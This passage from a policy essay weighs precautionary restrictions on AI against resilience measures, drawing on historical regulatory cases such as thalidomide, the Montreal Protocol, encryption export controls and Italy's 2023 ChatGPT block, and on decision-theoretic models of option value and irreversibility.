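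Chip supply is still more concentrated than this argument implies. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) acknowledges that one company, TSMC, makes most of the world's most advanced chips, using machines that only ASML can supply. It nevertheless predicts that this bottleneck will weaken, because smugglers have already moved restricted chips to China, Chinese firms have strong reasons to copy the technology, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Hendrycks and colleagues also accept that enforcing export controls between countries is much harder than adding location tracking to chips.

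AI Frontiers would prefer to regulate AI through standard-setting bodies like the US Food and Drug Administration. But the FDA also has to approve a new drug before a company may sell it in the United States. Licensing may suit AI even if AI is unlike uranium, at least for companies that openly sell access to their models. It mainly fails to stop people who never intended to apply for a licence.

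As an alternative, Kapoor and Narayanan propose many separate defences. They would use AI to look for weaknesses in schools, hospitals, power grids and small government offices, and would extend bug bounties beyond technology companies' products. In biology, an attacker needs materials, access to equipment and practical skills that no text fully teaches. Governments can therefore track dangerous materials and pay trusted experts to try to make a dangerous compound with AI's help, then close the gaps the experts find. If one of these defences fails, the others remain, and they also work against an attacker who uses no AI.

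The two authors admit that governments have invested little in resilience and call the record so far "underwhelming". Resilience needs money from a legislature and cooperation among many agencies, and they think the American government has become bad at both. They note that Congress had not acted even on measures both camps support, such as audits and legal protection for safety researchers. A restriction looks attractive by comparison, because the president can impose it quickly and the burden falls on the companies that made the technology. The admission weakens their case more than they acknowledge. If a government cannot organise backups for its hospitals, a restriction may be the only protection those hospitals get for several years. But a government that cannot fund backups may also be poor at inspecting data centres.

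Their reply is strongest against restriction as a substitute for preparation, and weaker against a restriction of a few months that defenders use well. They accept this when they say that limits on access might help in the short run. They also answer a broader proposal than Thompson has made, since they acknowledge that the details of the restrictions they criticise come from their own analysis.

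### The premises applied to the two threats

The premise that harm is irreversible mostly fails for the software-flaw threat, although stolen medical records can't be made secret again, and a patient may die while a hospital's computers are down. The premise about speed is stronger, because criminals can act within hours, faster than many hospitals can respond. The developer is the first to know what its model can do, but hospitals and software firms know more about their own systems, so it is useful to give them the model early. A general burden of proof makes little sense when withholding the model also keeps it from defenders. Together, the premises support tests before release and a short period of access for defenders only, but not a ban.

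The irreversible threat meets the premises about permanence and speed by definition. The developer can test whether its model gives dangerous help, but it will need outside specialists to judge the answers because much of the relevant knowledge is about laboratories rather than AI. Putting the burden of proof on the developer is reasonable here if it applies only to models with plausible biological dangers and the regulator states what evidence would be enough. Withholding the parameters of a model that fails such a test is easier to defend than licensing every frontier model, because publication can't be undone and most users can still use a version that refuses dangerous requests.

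A moratorium on training has to be justified by a different danger, such as an AI system escaping human control during development. The harm would be as permanent as that from a pandemic, and rules about release would come too late to prevent it. But there is less evidence about how it would happen, so officials have fewer narrow measures to choose from and less reason to be sure that a broad one is necessary. People who think the danger is realistic can defend a moratorium under the catastrophe version of the precautionary principle, while those who find it fanciful will say it doesn't meet the plausibility threshold, and neither side can yet point to a test that would change the other's mind.

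The case for restriction also depends on the restriction working, a premise its advocates often leave out. A ban on open weights in one country does little against a pathogen if a developer elsewhere publishes a model that can help make it. Careful companies then lose business and researchers lose access, while the attacker is delayed by a few months at most. For the irreversible threat, this is a stronger objection than Sunstein's paralysis objection, because a government can answer it only with evidence that the particular restriction will work.

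## What restrictions have prevented and cost

Governments restricted drugs, chemicals, power stations and software long before AI, often while scientists still disagreed about the danger. One of these restrictions probably prevented thousands of birth defects, and others probably caused deaths. The overall effect of such restrictions is hard to judge because nobody can observe the harms they prevented.

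### Thalidomide and the ozone layer

In September 1960 an American company asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to sell thalidomide, a sedative that was already popular in West Germany. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application, thought the evidence of safety was weak. The law then let the company start selling after 60 days unless the agency objected, so she kept asking for more data. Early in 1961 she read a British report that the drug had damaged some patients' nerves, and she asked for evidence that it was safe in pregnancy. In November a German doctor linked the drug to severe limb defects in newborns, and the German manufacturer withdrew it.

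About 10,000 babies worldwide had birth defects caused by thalidomide. The FDA counted 17 in the United States, where the company had given samples to more than 1,000 doctors. The simplest way to estimate how many cases Frances Kelsey prevented by refusing to approve the drug is to compare the United States with West Germany, which had about a million births a year and several thousand affected babies. The United States had more than four million births a year, so if American doctors had prescribed the drug as freely as West German doctors did, there might have been over 10,000 American cases.

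Kelsey had no evidence that thalidomide caused birth defects when she first objected to approving it. A general duty to show that drugs were safe protected people from a danger nobody had yet identified, which supports Thompson's worry that narrow measures miss unforeseen harms. But if thalidomide had been harmless, her questions would have looked like needless delay.

The protection of the ozone layer is a clearer case of governments acting on a theory. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone over Antarctica in 1985. Its cause was still in dispute in September 1987, when governments signed the Montreal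 Protocol and agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Strong evidence that CFCs were the cause came out within weeks, and governments later tightened the treaty to phase them out completely.

In 2009 Newman and colleagues at NASA simulated an atmosphere in which CFC production had kept growing by 3 percent a year. In the simulation, two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that the Montreal Protocol and its amendments will prevent about 2.3 million skin cancer deaths among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. Both estimates assume that nobody would have acted without the treaty. Governments would probably have acted eventually as the damage grew, so the benefit of acting in 1987 instead of, say, 1997 is smaller than these estimates suggest, though still likely to be large.

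The Montreal Protocol covered the whole world but at first restricted only eight chemicals, all with a known route to harm, so it was closer to targeted precaution than to a broad restriction. A few companies made most of the chemicals and could develop substitutes. Scientists can also detect cheating by sampling the air, whereas no instrument can detect a forbidden AI model in this way. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China, where emissions then fell.

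### How many alarms were false

The European Environment Agency, an EU body, collected cases in which governments had ignored warnings. Its *Twelve late lessons* explains that the editors asked each contributor when the first credible scientific warning came and what regulators did about it. A British factory inspector reported harm to asbestos workers in 1898, but the United Kingdom did not complete its ban until 1999. A Dutch study estimated that the Netherlands would have avoided about 34,000 deaths and illnesses if it had banned asbestos in 1965, when the link to one cancer was plausible but unproven, instead of in 1993.

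These cases show that waiting can be disastrous, but they don't show how often warnings are right. The European Environment Agency acknowledged this gap and included false alarms in a second volume. In that volume, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, by Hansen and Tickner, examines 88 alleged cases of needless regulation, found by searching the literature and interviewing experts. It compares each case with reviews by scientific bodies and counts it as a false alarm only if a government had acted and later evidence showed with high confidence that the suspected risk did not exist.

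| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer |
| Scientists have not settled the question | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| No government regulated it | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk raised another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

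Hansen and Tickner found only four false alarms in 88 cases and conclude that fear of false alarms is no reason to avoid precaution. That proportion depends heavily on which cases are counted. Among the 32 cases they classed simply as real or false, one in eight was false. If half of the 32 unsettled cases turn out to be harmless, the number of false alarms will rise from 4 to 20. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

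A risk can also be real without justifying a particular restriction. They put DDT in the "real" group, for example, but many critics of restrictions on DDT accept that it harms wildlife and oppose the restrictions because it also kills the mosquitoes that spread malaria. The publisher, the European Environment Agency, has a view on the wider dispute too. Its *More or less precaution?* attributes much of the opposition to precaution to "vested interests" and to scientists who demand too much evidence.

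Two of the four false alarms led to preparations instead of restrictions. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture encouraged farmers to plant extra corn because it expected a plant disease to destroy much of the harvest. In 1976, after twelve soldiers at a base in New Jersey caught a new strain of swine flu and one died, President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. The epidemic never came, but about 40 million people had the injection before officials stopped the programme over a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December they had reports of 107 cases of the syndrome and six deaths.

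One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. Others objected that distributing it then would take too long. A stored vaccine would have harmed nobody, but vaccinating people at once meant that the preparation carried risks of its own.

### The harms that nobody sees

Suppose regulators hold back 100 products, five of which would have caused disasters. If this prevents the disasters, critics will see 100 delayed products and no disasters, and can plausibly call every delay excessive. If regulators hold back nothing, the five disasters occur. Historians will probably find that someone warned about most of them, but are unlikely to write about the warnings against the 95 products that proved harmless.

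This is a selection problem, because the cases people can observe are not a fair sample of all the cases that matter. It also hides the harms of restriction. A patient who dies because a new drug is two years late usually doesn't know the drug exists, while a patient harmed by an approved drug may sue. Researchers therefore can't simply add up successes and failures. They need to estimate what would have happened otherwise, for example by studying a country that chose differently, running a simulation, or comparing regions that a rule affected to different degrees.

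Restrictions have three drawbacks: people lose the benefits of what they block, the activity moves to where the rule does not apply, and the rule stays in force after the reason for it is gone.

### Benefits forgone

After the thalidomide disaster, Congress passed a law in 1962 that required companies to prove that new drugs worked and to get the FDA's approval before selling them. In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs introduced each year had since fallen by more than half. He estimated that the loss to patients was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on their medicines. Critics replied that the decline had begun before the law and had also occurred in other countries. In 1978, Grabowski and colleagues therefore compared the United States with Britain, and still found that the productivity of drug research had fallen more in the United States.

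British patients also got several beta-blockers, a class of heart drug, years before Americans did. The delay kept useful drugs from Americans but spared them practolol, which its manufacturer had to withdraw from general use because it damaged some patients' eyes and the lining of the abdomen.

Later changes in the speed of approval allow a better test. From 1992, drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers and work to deadlines. Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster approvals saved well over 100,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn as unsafe took away at most 56,000. But another team found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, although FDA staff disputed the team's data.

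The right level of caution also depends on the disease. The FDA usually accepts about a 2.5 percent chance that a trial will make a useless drug look effective. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat calculated in 2019 that patients with pancreatic cancer, who have few other options, would be better off if the FDA accepted a chance of about 24 to 28 percent. For prostate cancer, which is less often deadly, they put the best level at 1.2 to 1.5 percent. A single safety standard for every AI model would probably also be too strict for some and too lenient for others.

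Japan's restriction of nuclear power after the 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant may have killed people by raising electricity prices. All the country's reactors stopped within 14 months, and power companies burned imported coal, gas and oil instead. Household electricity became as much as 38 percent more expensive in some regions, with larger increases where companies had relied more on nuclear power. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) used these regional differences to study monthly deaths in the 21 largest cities. They found that cold weather became deadlier as electricity prices rose, apparently because people used less heating.

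"Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle", a study of Japan's nuclear shutdown after the Fukushima accident, estimates that higher electricity prices caused at least 1,280 additional deaths in the cities it covered between 2011 and 2014. Those cities held 28 percent of the population, so the national total would be about 4,600 if the rest of Japan responded in the same way. For the accident itself, the paper cites projections of 130 eventual deaths from radiation and a newspaper's count of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation. Government campaigns to save electricity ran in the same years, so it is hard to attribute the whole effect to prices.

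The comparison with the accident is also less useful than it looks, because closing the reactors could not undo that accident. The relevant benefit of the closures is preventing harm from future accidents. Most of the deaths attributed to the accident in the comparison came from the evacuation, itself a precaution. The abstract of the published version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (2021), keeps the finding about cold weather but drops the comparison.

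Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors soon after the Fukushima accident and two more by the end of 2017. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, trained a statistical model on power plant output to predict what each plant would have produced every hour if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost electricity, and estimated the cost at 12 billion dollars a year, over 70 percent of it from deaths caused by air pollution. The published version (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) lowered the estimate to between 3 and 8 billion euros a year, still mostly from those deaths.

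Whether the phase-out was worthwhile depends on the risk of an accident. If a major accident would cost 400 billion euros, closing ten reactors would break even at a yearly risk of between 0.75 and 2 percent across all ten, or between one in 1,300 and one in 500 for each reactor. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,000 reactor-years with two accidents on this scale, Chernobyl and Fukushima, or one per 7,000 reactor-years. On these assumptions the phase-out cost much more than it saved, and Jarvis and colleagues reach the same conclusion. Two accidents are not much evidence, though. A 1975 American study cited by Hansen and Tickner put the chance of a lesser accident, like the one at Three Mile Island, anywhere between one in 250 and one in 25,000 reactor-years.

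### Activity moved elsewhere

In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption software as a weapon and restricted its export. Officials feared that criminals and hostile governments would use it to hide their messages. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the government also proposed giving itself hidden access to encrypted communications and criminally investigated a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and decisions by the administration eventually undid most of the restrictions.

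American companies could easily export only weak versions of their encryption products, many with 40-bit keys. In 1995 a French researcher found such a key in eight days by trying possible keys on his institute's idle computers. Foreign buyers could get stronger products elsewhere. A 1999 survey by George Washington University and a software company counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, predicted that the export controls would cost the American economy $35 billion to $96 billion over five years, but this was a forecast made during a political campaign against the controls.

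The fear behind the controls on encryption was reasonable, because criminals now use strong encryption to lock hospitals' files and demand ransoms. But online shopping and banking also depend on encryption, and the controls weakened it for honest users while foreign suppliers sold strong encryption to anyone. The main benefit of the controls would have been easier spying, but intelligence agencies keep such successes secret, so nobody outside government can say how large that benefit was.

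### Rules that outlive their reason

The United States relaxed the encryption controls in 2000, but many web servers still supported the weak "export" keys years later. In 2015 researchers discovered that attackers could trick browsers into using these keys, and that about a third of encrypted websites were vulnerable. Many of the engineers who ran those sites probably didn't know that their servers still supported the keys.

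Two of Hansen and Tickner's false alarms also lasted for years. After studies found bladder cancer in rats in 1977, American law required a health warning on products containing the sweetener saccharin. The warning stayed until 2000, although scientists had learned that saccharin caused cancer in rats by a process that does not seem to occur in people. In 1968 the FDA withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon because animals fed irradiated food had shown ill effects. The World Health Organization concluded in 1981 that irradiated food was safe, but consumers kept avoiding it even after the FDA began approving more uses.

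Hansen and Tickner add that both alarms did some good. The saccharin alarm gave companies more reason to develop other sweeteners, and researchers tested both saccharin and irradiation unusually thoroughly. Hansen and Tickner recommend regular reviews so that officials can change a rule as evidence arrives. These reviews can be hard to carry out, because companies that sell a substitute may come to depend on the rule.

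### Two pauses in biology

An expiry date or a condition for lifting the restriction can reduce this problem. In 1974 Paul Berg and other leading biologists asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried that bacteria carrying genes from cancer viruses, or genes for resistance to antibiotics, might escape and infect people. Nobody had shown that this would happen. Researchers appear to have respected the pause, and in February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar in California to replace it with safety rules matched to the danger of each experiment. The National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the work, issued rules in 1976 and began to relax them a few years later as evidence of safety grew.

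No known epidemic has come from this research. That could equally be because the precautions worked or because they were unnecessary, though later experience suggests that most of the experiments were safer than people had feared. The pause disrupted research little because it lasted only months, but the rules that followed disrupted it more. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to work with the human insulin gene had to travel to a high-security laboratory at Porton Down in England. Genentech built the gene from chemicals, which the rules did not cover, and produced human insulin first.

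The second pause covered research that makes viruses more contagious or deadly to learn how an epidemic might arise. In October 2014, after several accidents in federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS. It halted about 20 projects and later exempted about half of them, partly because some were developing treatments or animals for testing vaccines. In December 2017 it lifted the pause and introduced a review of each risky proposal.

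It is unclear whether this pause prevented anything. Laboratory accidents that start pandemics are so rare that three years would probably have passed without one anyway. The pause applied only to federal money, so private and foreign laboratories could continue. It did give officials time to commission a long study of the risks and benefits and to write the new review rules. Critics thought those rules were too narrow, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered another pause.

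### Italy's ChatGPT ban of 2023

Italy's four-week block of ChatGPT in April 2023 is the best-studied national restriction on an AI product. The country's data protection authority imposed the block because it saw no legal basis for OpenAI's mass collection of personal data, and lifted it after OpenAI responded to its concerns. The privacy problem was already partly established, so the block was not purely precautionary, but it does show what happens when a government suddenly removes a popular tool.

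In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) followed more than 8,000 programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, and compared the change in Italy with the change in Austria and France over the same days. Among programmers who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing a piece of software on a given day fell from roughly 2.4 to 1.2 percent. The effect disappeared after two working days. Broader measures of their activity showed no clear change.

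A year later the two economists replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which used over 36,000 programmers, added Spain and measured output differently. Experienced programmers' overall output did not change, although they did slightly less routine work such as fixing errors. Less experienced programmers were about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two working days of the ban. This may be because ChatGPT often gave wrong answers about code in 2023, and beginners lost time on mistakes they could not recognise. *Beyond Code* (2025), a separate analysis of the same ban, instead found that productivity fell by 8.7 percent in the first week.

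One ban, studied over a few days, has therefore produced estimates of a loss, a gain and no effect, depending on who and what the researchers counted. The ban was also easy to avoid. *Beyond Code* found that searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose during the ban and then fell back. Kreitmeir and Raschky also found more use of Tor, a tool for anonymous browsing. GitHub's AI coding assistant remained available throughout. Programmers rely on AI much more now, so the size of the effect in 2023 is a poor guide to how much a ban would affect them today. Attempts to get around a ban are more likely to recur.

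### What the EU AI Act may cost firms

Besides reporting serious incidents, providers of high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act must document how each system works, manage its risks and check that it meets the law before selling it. When the European Commission proposed the law in 2021, it estimated the costs for an average high-risk system worth 170,000 euros:

| Cost | Estimate in euros |
|---|---|
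| Meeting the requirements | 6,000 to 7,000 |
| Checking that the system complies | 3,000 to 7,500 |
| Human oversight, paid by the user | 5,000 to 8,000 a year |

The provider's share is 5 to 9 percent of the system's value. A study for the Commission, led by the Centre for European Policy Studies, also estimated that a company without a quality management system would spend 193,000 to 330,000 euros to set one up and about 71,000 euros a year to maintain it. A company selling 20 high-risk products would spend at most 16,500 euros per product on set-up, while a company selling only one might spend more on quality management than the product is worth.

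The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes strict technology rules, calculated in 2021 that the law would cost the European economy 31 billion euros over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost a fifth. Researchers who worked on the Commission's study replied that the Center had counted far too many systems as high-risk, that the true share was probably between 5 and 15 percent, and that many companies already do some of what the law requires. Their reply is persuasive about the total cost, but it does not reduce the cost to a small company with one high-risk product.

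Companies have yet to work under the full high-risk rules, so all these figures are forecasts. They also predate the duties that legislators later added for general-purpose models. The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, also burdens a wide range of software, and some of its effects have been measured. Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019 and found that about a third left after the law took effect, while the number of new apps fell by half. Many of the apps that left had few users, and the study did not put a value on the privacy that people gained. But the apps that nobody launched may have been the larger loss. The Commission's estimates count what companies spend to comply, so they would not include products that companies decided never to build.

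## Comparing the two with a decision model

Compliance costs, lost products and prevented disasters are hard to compare without a common scale. Nobody has reliable figures for a future AI threat, so the model below uses invented ones. It shows how the best policy changes as a threat becomes more likely, faster or easier to detect, but not whether any real restriction is worthwhile.

### A threat that may not be real

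Suppose a government fears one particular threat from AI. The threat is real with probability *p*, and if it is real, it will do 1,000 units of damage unless somebody reduces that damage. A unit could be a million dollars, with deaths and lost benefits converted into money.

Response capacity costs 5 and averts half the damage. A broad precautionary restriction costs 40, mostly in benefits forgone, and averts 80 percent. If the government uses both, the restriction cuts the damage from 1,000 to 200, and capacity then halves what remains to 100.

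The government pays for its policy whether or not the threat is real, but it suffers the remaining damage only if it is. The expected loss is therefore the policy's cost plus *p* times the remaining damage, where *p* is the probability that the threat is real.

| Policy | Cost | Damage left if the threat is real | Expected loss | Expected loss at *p* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000*p* | 100 |
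| Capacity alone | 5 | 500 | 5 + 500*p* | 55 |
| Restriction alone | 40 | 200 | 40 + 200*p* | 60 |
| Both | 45 | 100 | 45 + 100*p* | 55 |

Capacity beats doing nothing when 5 + 500*p* is less than 1,000*p*, which is when *p* is above 1 percent. Adding the restriction to capacity is worthwhile when 45 + 100*p* is less than 5 + 500*p*, which is when *p* is above 10 percent. Capacity alone is therefore best when *p* is between 1 and 10 percent, and both together are best above 10 percent.

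Restriction alone is never the best option with these numbers. It beats capacity alone only when *p* is above about 11.7 percent (35 divided by 300). At any *p* above 5 percent, adding capacity to the restriction is better than restriction alone, because the capacity averts an expected loss of 100*p* at a cost of 5.

These figures suit threats like the software flaw, where most of the damage is repairable. For a fast, irreversible harm such as an engineered pathogen, suppose capacity averts only 5 percent of the damage. Capacity alone then gives an expected loss of 5 + 950*p*. Capacity and the restriction together give 45 + 190*p*, because capacity removes 5 percent of the 200 that the restriction leaves.

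The restriction now beats doing nothing when 40 + 200*p* is less than 1,000*p*, which means when *p* is above 5 percent. Adding capacity to the restriction costs 5 and averts only 10*p*, so it is worthwhile only when *p* is above 50 percent. Restriction alone is best between 5 and 50 percent. Capacity alone is never best, because it beats doing nothing only when *p* is above 10 percent, where the restriction is already far better.

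The results depend heavily on what share of the damage each policy averts. Evidence from floods, pandemics and drug regulation gives only a rough idea of those shares for AI.

### Restricting only after confirmation

A government can also build capacity now, monitor the threat and impose the restriction only if monitoring confirms that the threat is real. This avoids an unnecessary restriction, but some damage may occur before anyone detects the threat. Let *w* be the share of the damage that occurs before detection.

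In the slow case, the government always pays 5 for capacity, which here includes the monitors. If the threat is real, it also pays 40 for the restriction. The early share of the damage meets capacity alone, which leaves 500*w*. The rest meets both policies, which leaves 100 × (1 − *w*). At *p* = 10 percent, the expected loss is

5 + 0.1 × [40 + 500*w* + 100(1 − *w*)] = 5 + 0.1 × (140 + 400*w*) = 19 + 40*w*.

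The best immediate policy has a loss of 55, so waiting is better until *w* reaches 90 percent. At that point, a restriction would avert only another 40 of damage, which equals the loss the restriction itself causes.

In the fast case, the same steps give

5 + 0.1 × [40 + 950*w* + 190(1 − *w*)] = 5 + 0.1 × (230 + 760*w*) = 28 + 76*w*.

Immediate restriction loses 60, so waiting is better only if 76*w* is less than 32, which means *w* must be below about 42 percent. Waiting would be worse for a pathogen that infects most of its eventual victims before laboratories notice it, but might be better for one that spreads slowly at first.

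Waiting also becomes less attractive as the threat becomes more likely, because the restriction is more likely to be needed. The table gives the largest share of early damage at which waiting still beats every immediate policy.

| Probability that the threat is real | Slow case | Fast case |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 88% |
| 10% | 90% | 42% |
| 20% | 40% | 19% |
| 50% | 10% | 5% |

*Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes a similar pattern in climate policy. Waiting can be best if scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but acting early is better if they learn slowly and a tipping point may come soon.

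The calculation assumes that a late restriction can still reduce the damage that has not yet occurred. This can be false after an open-weight release. If the dangerous model is already on thousands of private computers when the monitors confirm the threat, a restriction may prevent none of that damage. In the fast case, the government would then lose 5 + 0.1 × 950 = 100, the same as if it had done nothing, compared with 60 for restricting immediately.

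### The value of keeping a choice open

Waiting is valuable in the model because the government can still choose after it learns more. Economists call this benefit option value. Arrow and Fisher developed the idea for irreversible decisions in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), as did the economist Claude Henry in separate work the same year.

*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates the argument with a piece of land that its owner can preserve or develop in each of two periods. Development is permanent. The owner doesn't know how valuable the preserved land will be in the second period, but will find out before that period begins.

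In an invented example, developing a wetland now yields 2 in the first period and 30 in the second, a total of 32. Preserving it yields nothing in the first period and either 50 or nothing in the second, with equal chances. An analyst who uses averages will value preservation at 25, less than the 30 from development, and recommend building at once. But an owner who waits can preserve the wetland if it proves valuable and develop it if it doesn't. Waiting therefore yields either 50 or 30 with equal chances, an average of 40, which is more than the 32 from developing now.

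In general, let *N* be the second-period value of the land if it is still natural and *D* its value if developed, and let E stand for the average over everything that might happen. The option value is

E[max(*N*, *D*)] − max(E[*N*], E[*D*]).

The first term is the average result of choosing after learning, and the second is the result of choosing based on averages alone. In the example, the difference is 40 − 30 = 10. The difference cannot be negative, because an owner who learns something useless can still make the choice that looked best beforehand. Fisher remarks that generations of cost-benefit analysts, including himself, have used the averages anyway.

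He also shows that this is the same quantity economists use for business investments. A firm that can postpone building a factory holds something like a call option, the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. The right to postpone is valuable only because the firm can learn something while it waits and still change its decision. The OECD similarly says that option value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. If no test or study could reveal whether an AI threat is real before the harm arrives, waiting would have no option value.

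If detection comes before any damage in the AI model, *w* is zero. At *p* = 10 percent, the slow-case loss then falls from 55 to 19. The option is therefore worth 36, which is the restriction's cost of 40 multiplied by the 90 percent chance that it proves unnecessary. When *w* is above zero, delay adds expected damage of 40*w* in the slow case and 76*w* in the fast one, so waiting can be the worse choice even when the option has a positive value.

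### When better science justifies early prevention

*Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) examines whether a government that expects scientists to know more soon should restrict more or less in the meantime. It compares two imaginary societies that face the same risk. Both use a product whose harm depends on total use over time, as with asbestos or carbon dioxide, but scientists in only one society will learn more before the second period.

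The society that expects to learn has a reason to use more of the product now, because it can cut back later if the news is bad. It also has a reason to use less now. Its later use will depend on what scientists find, which makes its future more variable, and cautious people prepare for a variable future by making sacrifices early. Gollier and colleagues call the first strategy "learn then act" and the second "act then learn".

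Which effect is stronger depends on how people value consumption. Let *v*(*x*) measure how well off people are when they consume an amount *x*. Risk aversion, *A* = −*v*″/*v*′, measures how much people dislike a gamble. Prudence, *P* = −*v*‴/*v*″, measures how strongly an uncertain future makes them save. Gollier and colleagues prove that the prospect of better science justifies less use now only if *P* is larger than 2*A*. This condition is also sufficient if the risk is small or has only two possible outcomes. For larger risks with more than two outcomes, the answer may depend on the details of the risk unless *v* belongs to one particular family of functions.

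In a common version of *v*, a single number *γ* describes people's aversion to a given percentage loss, which is the same at every level of wealth. Then *A* = *γ*/*x* and *P* = (*γ* + 1)/*x*, so *P* exceeds 2*A* only if *γ* is below 1. Someone with *γ* equal to 1 is indifferent to a coin toss that would either double or halve her wealth, and someone with a lower *γ* would accept it. The condition therefore holds only if people are fairly tolerant of risk, which is surprising in an argument for precaution. Published estimates of *γ* range from 0.1 to 100.

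In their simulation with *γ* = 0.5, first-period use of the product fell from 10 to 4 as the expected information improved from none to the best level they tried. It fell below 2 when society could not remove what had already accumulated. With *γ* = 2, better information increased early use if the accumulation could be removed. With *γ* = 1, information made no difference unless accumulation was irreversible, in which case good enough information reduced early use.

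Uncertainty alone is therefore a weak argument for restricting AI while research continues. The prospect that scientists will soon understand the danger is a reason to wait as well as a reason to act. Irreversible harm is a better reason to act, and it is the only one of these considerations that matters in the invented model, because the model adds up losses and ignores attitudes to risk.

### Why both sides can claim option value

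A restriction can also be hard to reverse. *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) distinguishes two kinds of irreversibility. Environmental damage may be permanent, which favours acting early. But nobody can recover a policy's sunk costs if it turns out to have been unnecessary, which favours waiting.

He gives an example in which a policy to end some pollution costs $2 billion. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year, but in ten years that figure will turn out to be either $10 or $30, with equal probability. The policy's expected benefits are $2.5 billion, so adopting it now would pass an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. But waiting ten years and adopting it only if the damage proves to be $30 a ton is worth $87 million more than adopting it now.

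That result assumes that 2 percent of the pollution disappears naturally each year. If only 1 percent does, the damage lasts longer and acting now is better by $162 million. Greater uncertainty about the damage can favour waiting. When Pindyck changes the possible damage to zero or $40 a ton and keeps the 2 percent rate, the advantage of waiting grows to $506 million, because a government that acted early would regret it more if the pollution proved harmless.

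Advocates and opponents of restricting AI can both use this reasoning. Advocates can point to open-weight releases, which nobody can take back. Opponents reply that a licensing law creates an agency, specialised lawyers and companies that benefit from keeping competitors out, so a legislature may find it hard to repeal. The economist Sims writes that sunk costs and political inflexibility often have a larger effect on environmental policy than irreversible damage does. That may not be true for a possible pandemic, where the permanent damage could be much larger than the cost of an unnecessary rule.

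The conflict is smaller if a government can lift a restriction and recover part of its cost. Suppose the government builds capacity and restricts at the same time, then lifts the restriction if the threat proves unreal and recovers half of the restriction's cost. In the slow case at *p* = 10 percent, this reduces the loss from 55 to 55 − 0.9 × 20 = 37. Restricting first now beats waiting if more than 45 percent of the damage would fall before detection, down from 90 percent. In the fast case, the loss falls to 64 − 18 = 46, and the threshold falls from 42 to about 24 percent. Rules such as the saccharin warning lasted for decades, which is a reason to doubt that governments will recover this much.

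The calculation also assumes that people learn as much under the restriction as they would without it. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by waiting, in which researchers study a technology while its scale stays the same, from learning by doing, which happens as its use expands. Wider use reveals problems that researchers would not find in a laboratory, but it may also spread a danger that nobody can remove.

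One proposal is to cap how far a technology can grow in each period and revise the cap as evidence arrives. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself. The developer knows at least as much as the regulator but gives too little weight to harm or too much to its own gains. The cap stops the developer from going faster than the regulator would. If the developer chooses to stay below the cap, it may have learned something bad or may want to keep its options open, and the public also benefits from that caution.

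Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule in their model guarantees the public a better worst-case result, whatever the developer knows or prefers within their assumptions. They also show that, when growth comes in a limited number of steps, this rule is the only one with that guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to replace later. Slower growth can also give other people time to develop vaccines or pass laws, and the results still hold when Koh and Sanguanmoo add this benefit to the model.

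The proof supports a flexible limit over a permanent ban or a fixed ceiling, but it doesn't determine how high the limit should be. The model has one developer and a regulator that can measure the technology's scale and enforce the limit. A government whose companies compete with foreign ones has a harder problem.

### Choosing without a probability

The analysis so far has required a value for *p*. Many people dislike bets with unknown odds. In *Precautionary principle*, Gollier and Treich list this aversion to ambiguity among the economic effects that may support precaution. They also warn that interest groups may exploit a lack of evidence.

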